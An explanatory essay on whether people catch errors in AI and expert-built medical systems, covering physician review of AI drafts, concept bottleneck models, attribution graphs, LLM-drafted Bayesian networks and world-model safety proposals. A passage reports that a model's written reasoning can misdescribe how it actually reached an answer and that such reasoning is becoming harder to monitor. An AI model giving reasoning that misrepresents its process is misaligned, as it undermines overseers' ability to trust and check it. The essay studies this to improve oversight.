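PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors each dealt with 18 messages from fictitious patients, using replies drafted by AI, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the doctors did not deal with the errors adequately, which implies a detection rate of 25% to 35%.

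Doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Some doctors seem to have changed the wording of a draft but left the mistake in place. Medical Economics reports that all but one of the doctors sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions.

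Doctors who received error-free suggestions chose the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors whose suggestions included errors. If the second group also scored 90.5% on its three cases with error-free suggestions, it was right in about 62% of the cases with faulty suggestions. The trial does not show how often doctors detected errors, because some never looked at the suggestions. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of doctors in each group consulted GPT-4o.

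Doctors did better with one error that a language model made on its own. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one that recorded a splint and dressing the patient had never received. Five of the six doctors who used the draft removed the error, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. A procedure that never happened is probably easier to notice than plausible but wrong advice, and one error is too few to estimate a general rate.

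The same audit found six omissions. These seem less serious, because doctors who wrote the notes by hand left out the same items 21 times out of 36. But omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three audits from other settings, where AI programs wrote notes from recorded consultations (cited in Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*).

Hospitals cannot have a doctor compare every note with a full transcript, so some developers use a second language model to check the notes. Fox and colleagues tested this with pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the checking model gave the faulty note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on its instructions. When a fact was missing, it did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Doctors do not seem to share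 this weakness, since Fox and colleagues cite another study by Biro's group in which doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors.

The checking model improved when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete notes. Specific questions had similarly helped Nathwani with Pathfinder.

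A doctor's review is also less useful when the doctor and the model make the same mistakes, and *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes auditing this overlap. Suppose a model is wrong for 10% of patients and a doctor working alone would be wrong for 20%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong for 2% of patients. If they tend to be wrong about the same patients, the figure could be as high as 10%, in which case the doctor's review would catch none of the model's errors. Some overlap seems likely, since language models learn much of their medicine from what doctors have written.

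### Citations and written reasoning

A language model can give its reviewer more to check by citing sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with links to its sources. They asked 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then with CORA's answer. The doctors also judged whether each source supported that answer.

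CORA raised the doctors' overall accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, a doctor had been right and CORA was wrong.

| The doctor's view of CORA's sources | Cases | Doctor kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported CORA's answer | 25 | 23 (92.0%) |
| At least one source supported it | 23 | 8 (34.8%) |

CORA made these mistakes itself, so there is no doubt about whether they are realistic, as there could be with planted errors. But the figures do not prove that the citations misled the doctors. Doctors judged the sources before giving their final answer, but those who already found CORA convincing may have judged its sources more generously, despite instructions to keep the two questions separate. Either way, checking the sources did not protect most of the doctors who believed the sources supported a wrong answer.

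Language models can also write out their reasoning step by step, which researchers call a chain of thought. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether this reasoning helps 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 difficult cases. Some radiologists had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats.

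| Format | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists followed it when the diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
| Five diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% | 80.0% |

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors.

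The right-hand column does not support that conclusion very well. Radiologists followed wrong answers about 30% of the time whether or not they could read the reasoning. Part of the overall improvement may have come from GPT-4 giving more correct answers when it wrote out its reasoning. Radiologists still did better with written reasoning in an analysis that adjusted for this, perhaps because the reasoning persuaded them to accept correct answers. But the reasoning had no significant effect in an analysis limited to cases where GPT-4's answers were correct in all three formats or wrong in all three.

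The list of five diagnoses did worst, although it resembles how doctors normally consider a case. A ranked list with reasons for every entry may have looked carefully thought out, so radiologists accepted its first entry even when it was wrong.

Another difficulty is that written reasoning may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked how it had added 36 and 59, it produced a description of the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the one. In fact, one set of its features had estimated the sum's rough size while another computed the last digit. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that written reasoning is becoming a less complete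 record of how models reach their answers, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it.

### Features inside a language model

Lindsey and colleagues found the two routes for addition by making an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led from one prompt to one answer. They also made a graph for a medical diagnosis.

The individual nodes of a language model are hard to name because each responds to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the nodes' calculations using 30 million replacement units, called features. A penalty during training limited the network to a few active features at a time. These features respond to a single recognisable subject more often than the original nodes do.

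The training does not name the features. To name one, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly, looks at which words it makes the model more likely to produce, and writes a label. If the passages are all about high blood pressure in pregnancy, the label might be "pre-eclampsia", a dangerous condition with that symptom. Researchers then group features that have similar labels and do similar things.

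For a particular prompt, a program works out how strongly each active feature influences the others:

influence of feature A on feature B = activity of A × weight from A to B

These influences become the arrows of the graph. The program holds some parts of the original model fixed, including which earlier words affect later ones, so the weights apply only to that prompt. It then removes the least important features and arrows so that a person can read the graph.

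In the medical example, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant. She has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98, and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. The researchers asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about, and the model's answer was visual disturbances.

That is a sensible question, because visual disturbances are a warning sign of pre-eclampsia. The condition is not named in the prompt or in the suggested symptom. In the graph, features for pregnancy, high blood pressure, headache and abnormal liver tests lead to features that the researchers labelled "pre-eclampsia". These lead to features for its other signs. Weaker paths run through features for gallbladder and bile duct disease, which could also explain the pain.

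The researchers tested this interpretation by suppressing the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The suggested question then changed to one about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder or bile duct disease. If the features had only been active at the same time, suppressing them should not have changed the question in this way.

The method has large gaps. In a broad test, the replacement features gave the same next word as the original model for only about half of the prompts. The graph includes extra nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and nobody can name these nodes. The researchers say they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also chose a textbook case that the model answered well, so the example does not show how often a specialist would find a mistake this way.

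### Names that researchers can test

The builder of a hand-built network chooses the names first, and Wentworth complained that the program never uses them. In an attribution graph, people add the names afterwards, whereas the designers of a concept bottleneck model choose its concepts before training. A name added afterwards is easier to test by experiment than one that a pathologist defined in advance, though it may sound less trustworthy.

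Suppressing a feature is one such experiment. The equivalent in a hand-built network is setting a node called "pre-eclampsia" to "absent" and checking whether the predicted symptoms change. They would change even if people used the name incorrectly, because the builder wrote that relationship into the tables.

A reviewer can also run new text through a language model and record when a feature is active. Although nobody wrote down the rule for when the feature becomes active, the reviewer can apply it to thousands of cases this way without relying on the feature's label. The swine fever network has no such rule for snivelling, which a vet enters by hand.

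A doctor could contribute most by checking whether features are named correctly. Suppressing the "pre-eclampsia" features shows that they affect the model's answer, but suppressing features for any high blood pressure in pregnancy might have the same effect. An obstetrician could write 100 cases of pre-eclampsia and 100 of high blood pressure in pregnancy without pre-eclampsia. If the features were active in 95 of the first set and 80 of the second, the name "pre-eclampsia" would be too narrow. An interpretability researcher without medical training might not think to make that comparison.

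Such a test still uses descriptions of patients, so it cannot show whether the person who wrote "headache" in the notes asked the patient about it properly. This problem affects both kinds of model.

Hand-built networks are still better for checking a medical fact, such as how often pre-eclampsia causes visual disturbances. The weight between two features in an attribution graph is not a probability, and there is no published figure to compare it with. Suppressing a feature is also a much less precise way to correct a mistake than editing a hand-built network, because it can affect answers to many other prompts.

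Pathfinder's tables apply to every patient with any combination of its findings, so correcting one entry corrects it for all of them. An attribution graph explains only one answer to one prompt. If the woman in the example had been 45 and not pregnant, the researchers would have needed a new graph. Reviewing a language model this way therefore depends, as running test cases does, on choosing patients who would reveal a fault.

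## Systems that combine expert-built structure with neural networks

An expert can check the medical facts in a hand-built network, but only a neural network can read an X-ray or a page of notes. Researchers have tried many ways to combine these advantages in one system. *Symbols and Neurons*, by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, reviews 273 studies that join neural networks to rules, logic or other readable forms. About 45% of the studies combined the two in a single hybrid system, and few tested the result on people.

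The main designs differ in what an expert can check.

| Design | What people supply | What a program supplies | What an expert can check by reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert graph with learned probabilities | Variables and arrows | Probability tables | The arrows, and the tables for one set of patients |
| Expert graph refined by data | A starting graph | Changes to the arrows, and the tables | Each changed arrow |
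| Classifier that feeds a Bayesian network | The Bayesian network | The classifier | The network, including the classifier's stated error rates |
| Concept bottleneck model | A list of concepts, and labelled examples | Both stages of the model | The concept scores for one patient |
| Network drafted by a language model | Corrections | The first draft | The whole network |

### Expert graphs fitted to patient records

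In the simplest combination, which has no neural network, experts draw the arrows of a Bayesian network and a program estimates the probabilities from patient records, as in the later version of HEPAR II. Experts can read the resulting tables, but the probabilities may not suit another hospital, as happened when HEPAR II's were taken from Warsaw to Rotterdam.

A program can also use the records to improve the arrows. *ExpertBayes* (Almeida, Ferreira and colleagues, 2014) started from hand-built graphs for prostate and breast cancer. The program picks two variables at random and removes or reverses the arrow between them, or adds one if there is none. It then re-estimates the affected tables and counts how many patients the new network classifies correctly. Every attempt starts from the original graph, so the network it selects differs from the original by a single arrow.

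| Patients | Always choosing the commoner outcome | Original graph | After one change | Graph learned from data alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 496 with prostate cancer | 71% | 74% | 76% | 71–74% |
| 100 with a breast finding, 34 variables | 55% | 49% | 63% | 57–59% |
| 241 with a breast finding, 8 variables | 63% | 49% | 64% | 79–80% |

The figures are shares of test patients classified correctly. Specialists built the first two graphs, and the researchers adapted the third from the second. Both of the original breast cancer graphs did worse than giving every patient the same answer. Almeida and colleagues conclude that starting from an expert's graph works better than learning from data alone, because it performed better across a range of decision thresholds. However, the result in the last row contradicts this conclusion at the threshold used in the table.

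A specialist can easily review the program's work because it adds only one arrow. For prostate cancer, the arrow linked diastolic blood pressure to survival, and the researchers left specialists to decide whether that made clinical sense. In one of the breast cancer networks, the program achieved a perfect score at one threshold by drawing an arrow to the diagnosis from a variable that recorded nearly the same information. Most people would be suspicious of that score, and they could trace it to the new arrow.

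Experts can also restrict the program before it starts. Flores, Nicholson and colleagues (2011), in *Incorporating expert knowledge when learning Bayesian network structure*, gave a learning program several kinds of advice about heart failure. The most detailed kind specified individual causes and effects, and the simplest only sorted the variables into a rough time order. The program did better with the time order than with the detailed advice or no advice. This makes sense, because a doctor who is unsure which variables directly affect one another still knows that a patient's sex comes before the symptoms.

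*Clinically Explainable Prediction of Immunotherapy Response Integrating Radiomics and Clinico-Pathological Information*, a lung cancer study, presents a graph, learned from scans and clinical data, with an arrow from the patient's outcome to smoking. A time order would have prevented this error. The developers recognised the mistake. They were using the graph to produce sentences from which a language model would write reports, and they discarded sentences that made no clinical sense. A doctor who read only the reports would therefore not have known about the arrow. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* recommends that an expert check the learned graph itself for false relationships.

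### A classifier that supplies the findings

In another design, a neural network reads an image or a doctor's notes and passes a finding to a Bayesian network, which treats it like a laboratory result. The expert can check how much weight the Bayesian network gives the finding, because the neural network's error rates are in a probability table, but cannot check how the neural network reached it. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, favours blending deep learning with interpretable parts, arguing that simple models alone may not be feasible in medicine.

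Suppose 5% of patients have a disease, and a classifier looks for it on X-rays. In tests, the classifier detected 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% of patients without the disease. The builder enters both figures in the table, and a radiologist compares them with the test report and approves them. If the classifier flags a patient, the network calculates

P(disease | positive) = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.0925 = 0.49

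A new hospital then installs the system. It has different scanners, and there the classifier detects only 60% of cases and flags 30% of the other patients. The right answer is now

P(disease | positive) = (0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.315 = 0.10

The network still gives 0.49, about five times the correct probability. After a negative result, it gives 0.006 when the probability should be 0.03. The arrows and arithmetic are right, and the table matches the test report. The radiologist could not have found this grounding error by reading the network, because "classifier positive" no longer refers to the same kind of patient.

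Such changes are common. Grote points out that hospitals use different cameras, treat different patients and label their data differently, and that deep learning is especially vulnerable to these differences because it uses so many inputs. Some networks for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

Counting the positives would reveal the problem in this example. According to the table, the classifier should flag about 93 of every 1,000 patients, but at the new hospital it flags 315. The count alone cannot show whether the classifier has got worse or the disease is more common there. A classifier can also get worse without changing the count. If it detected 30% of cases and wrongly flagged about 8% of other patients, it would still flag about 93 in 1,000, but the probability of disease after a positive result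 would be only 0.16.

A more reliable check is to compare the classifier's output with confirmed diagnoses at the new hospital. With 100 confirmed cases, the hospital could estimate the detection rate to within about 10 percentage points, but it would have to examine about 2,000 patients to find that many. The builder could then correct the network by changing two numbers, without retraining the classifier.

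Adding a second classifier creates a structural problem. Suppose both classifiers have the original error rates and read the same X-ray, and the network has no arrow between their results. If both results are positive, the network gives a probability of 0.94. But if both classifiers respond to exactly the same features, the second adds no information and the correct probability is still 0.49. An expert can see from the graph that the arrow is missing, but needs to know how the classifiers behave to judge whether it matters.

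### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that must first predict named concepts and then base its answer on them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes one that grades arthritis in knee X-rays. The training data include a radiologist's overall grade for each knee, from 0 to 3, and ten features such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. One part of the model, g, turns an X-ray x into ten concept scores. Another part, f, turns those scores into a grade:

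grade = f(g(x))

The second part, f, receives only the scores. A radiologist who disagrees with the score for bone spurs can replace it, and f will recalculate the grade. Researchers call this replacement an intervention.

The builder can train the model in three ways. The first is to train g and f separately, using the radiologists' own values for the ten features to train f. The second is to train g first and then train f on the scores g produces. The third is to train both together and choose how much weight to give the accuracy of the concepts relative to the accuracy of the grade.

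The knee models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 of a grade, about the same as an ordinary neural network. Replacing two of the ten scores with the radiologists' values reduced the error to about 0.3. But in a model whose parts had been trained together with little weight on the concepts, putting in the correct values made the predicted grades slightly less accurate.

Correcting a model's concepts can introduce errors even when it improves overall accuracy. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), such corrections raised a model's accuracy at identifying birds from 76.5% to 83.2%. They fixed 61% of the wrong answers but made 10% of the right ones wrong.

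### When people make the corrections

In those tests, a computer copied the right values from the data, whereas people have to notice the wrong ones themselves. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 doctors with dermatology expertise to diagnose ten skin images each. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images.

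Seven of the doctors adjusted concept scores, a total of 93 times. The scores generally became more accurate, but the model's diagnoses did not. Only 14 of the adjustments changed the diagnosis. The doctors who made adjustments diagnosed 78.6% of the images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the others. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than the doctors did. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The doctors also made some of the adjustments to see how the model would respond.

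A larger study, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 members of the public either identify fraudulent emails or tell two species of sparrow apart. The models used six concepts and classified eight of each person's ten items correctly.

| Help received | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
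| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and the concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the concepts as well as the answer made no significant difference overall. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than for people who saw only the answer. Motivation may explain part of that difference, although excluding the same kind of people made no difference for emails.

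For sparrows, people in the study changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts were vaguer, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the right ones. They therefore left at least two-thirds of the wrong concepts unchanged, even ones as visible as a striped chest. Some may have noticed an error but left it because they already knew their answer.

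### When a concept score carries other information

A concept score can contain information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to decide whether each digit was odd or even. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". Half of the remaining digits were odd, so a model that used only those values could do no better than 50%, but their model was right 69% of the time.

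It could do this because the scores were graded rather than "yes" or "no". An untidy 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it gets a slightly higher score for "is a 4". The second part of the model learned to use such differences, even though the researchers had trained the concepts first, without reference to odd and even numbers.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model gains beyond what the true concepts could provide:

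leakage = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy with the true concepts, 0)

For the digits, this is 69% − 50%, or 19 percentage points.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, explain why this matters to a doctor by imagining a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for that. During training, it may learn to raise the score for "high grade" when the biopsy contains hints of spread. Suppose a patient has a low-grade tumour that has spread, and the model gives "high grade" a score of 0.8 and recommends aggressive treatment. A pathologist sees that the grade is low and changes the score to 0. The model then recommends mild treatment, because the correction also removed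 its only sign that the cancer had spread.

The pathologist was right about the grade. Reading the model's score would not have revealed the underlying problem, but reading its list of concepts might have, since any oncologist would ask where the model records whether the cancer has spread.

Rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes much of the hidden information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts could together convey more information than expected. Other designs represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes tends to increase leakage.

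A model can also have a low leakage score when its concepts reveal little about how it reached its answer. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one of four designs scored almost zero because it predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model that uses only the listed concepts will be less accurate. It proposes accepting leakage as long as correcting the concepts still improves the model's answer, and training the model to do well once someone has corrected all of them.

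But a busy doctor will usually correct only one or two concepts. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested partial correction on bird models with 50 concepts, trained as Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. They corrected the concepts one at a time, in many random orders. The models did slightly better once all 50 were correct, but in 91.2% of the orders, there was some point at which the model did worse on average than with no corrections.

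Verghese and colleagues then added a training penalty for any single correction that made the answer worse. This reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and shrank the average worst setback by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The problem was worse when the listed concepts left out more of the relevant information. An expert can therefore help most by pointing out missing concepts before training.

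### Networks drafted by language models

Interviews are slow, so researchers have started using language models to write the first draft of a Bayesian network. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), a program gives a language model descriptions of the variables and prompts it for all the arrows at once. The model must list the arrows in two formats, and the program prompts it again if the graph is invalid, for example because the arrows form a loop. This check cannot detect medically wrong arrows.

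Language models can also fill in a Bayesian network's probability tables. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) reports that combining their estimates with data improved the probabilities, even when there was a lot of data.

The best evidence on arrows comes from obstetrics, where *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (2026) compared draft graphs with one that experts had built. Language models found more of the experts' arrows than programs that learned only from data, but they also added more arrows that were not in the experts' graph. When another program used data to prune a draft, it removed some false arrows along with some weak but real ones. In obstetrics, this pruning more than doubled the number of wrong causal conclusions.

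These comparisons assume that the experts' graph is right. An extra arrow counts as false even if it belongs in the graph and the experts forgot it, as Nathwani forgot some useful findings in Pathfinder. The same study used ALARM, the well-known anaesthesia network, but a language model may have seen it during training. *Scalability of Bayesian Network Structure Elicitation with Large Language Models* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín-Diz, 2025) found that some widely known networks are unsuitable as tests for this reason.

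Working on small parts of a network helped Nathwani, but it does not necessarily help a language model. In *Decomposition Does Not Help* (2026), researchers grouped variables with similar meanings, had a language model draw a graph for each group, and merged the results. The merged graphs were much worse than graphs the model drew all at once. The researchers think this is partly because variables with similar meanings may not affect one another. Nathwani's small networks grouped findings by the diseases they help to tell apart, not by meaning.

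It is harder to say whether experts catch the errors in a draft. In *Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (2026), two clinicians rated 50 links that a language model had proposed for a medical knowledge graph, which stores facts as links but has no probability tables. The average rating was 4.84 out of 5. The ratings alone don't establish whether nearly all the links were right or the clinicians were too generous. The clinicians also rated only proposed links, so the average doesn't measure omissions.

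*InsightFlow* (2026) used a stricter procedure for graphs of patients' mental health problems. Five psychology trainees and practitioners scored each graph on completeness and other criteria without knowing where it came from. But a score for a whole graph does not show how many wrong arrows the raters noticed. Measuring that would require drafts with known errors, like the replies to patients in the study by Biro and colleagues. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Bayesian networks.

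Suppose the right graph has 30 arrows. A program that learns from data finds 12 of them and adds 3 false ones, while a language model finds 21 and adds 14 false ones. An expert who starts from the language model's draft has to reject 14 arrows and think of 9 missing ones. An expert who starts from the program's draft has to reject 3 and think of 18. Thinking of missing arrows is hard, so the language model's draft is the better start if experts are good at rejecting false ones. If they accept most of what they see, the finished network could contain ten or more false arrows that an expert has approved. *ANCHOR* (2026), which describes another system of this kind, warns that structure invented by the language model can pass into the Bayesian network.

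### World models for AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want to use inspectable models on a much larger scale. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of an AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier has to prove that a proposed action meets the specification according to the world model. The paper ranks world models by how much assurance they offer. One of the higher levels is a probabilistic causal model that human experts have fully audited. Such an audit would be an expert review of something like a very large Bayesian network.

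The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. The agency originally planned to build specialised AI systems as well as the mathematical tools for modelling and proof, but has since decided to concentrate on the tools.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a related system, Scientist AI, in 2025. It would have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would answer questions by weighting those theories by their probability. It could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's action would cause harm, and blocking the action if the chance was too high. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop it. Both proposals are still research projects.

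One objection is that a world model would be too large for experts to check. Pathfinder already has more numbers than a second expert could realistically review, and a model of everything a capable AI could affect would be far larger. Supporters reply that a world model need only cover one task, such as balancing an electricity grid, and that it can use cautious upper limits where exact probabilities are unknown. Supporters also suggest that AI could help write and check the model. Limiting the model to one task is a persuasive answer for narrow tasks, but it gives no assurance about an AI that acts outside them. Using AI to write the model depends on experts catching its errors, and nobody has yet measured how well they do this for drafted Bayesian networks.

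Wentworth's complaint about names suggests a different objection, that the world model may be wrongly grounded. A proof shows only what follows from that model. In the classifier example, a verifier could validly prove that at least 48% of patients who test positive have the disease, but the true figure at the new hospital would be 10%.

Supporters have partial answers to this too. Scientist AI would distinguish between the fact that somebody said something and whether it is true, much as CHILD has separate variables for an enlarged ventricle and the report of one. A guaranteed safe system could also monitor whether events match the world model's predictions and switch to a simple, cautious backup if they do not. At the new hospital, the monitor would soon detect that 315 patients per 1,000 were testing positive when the model predicted 93. Unless somebody also confirmed the diagnoses, it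 would miss the problem with the classifier that finds 30% of cases and still flags 93 patients.
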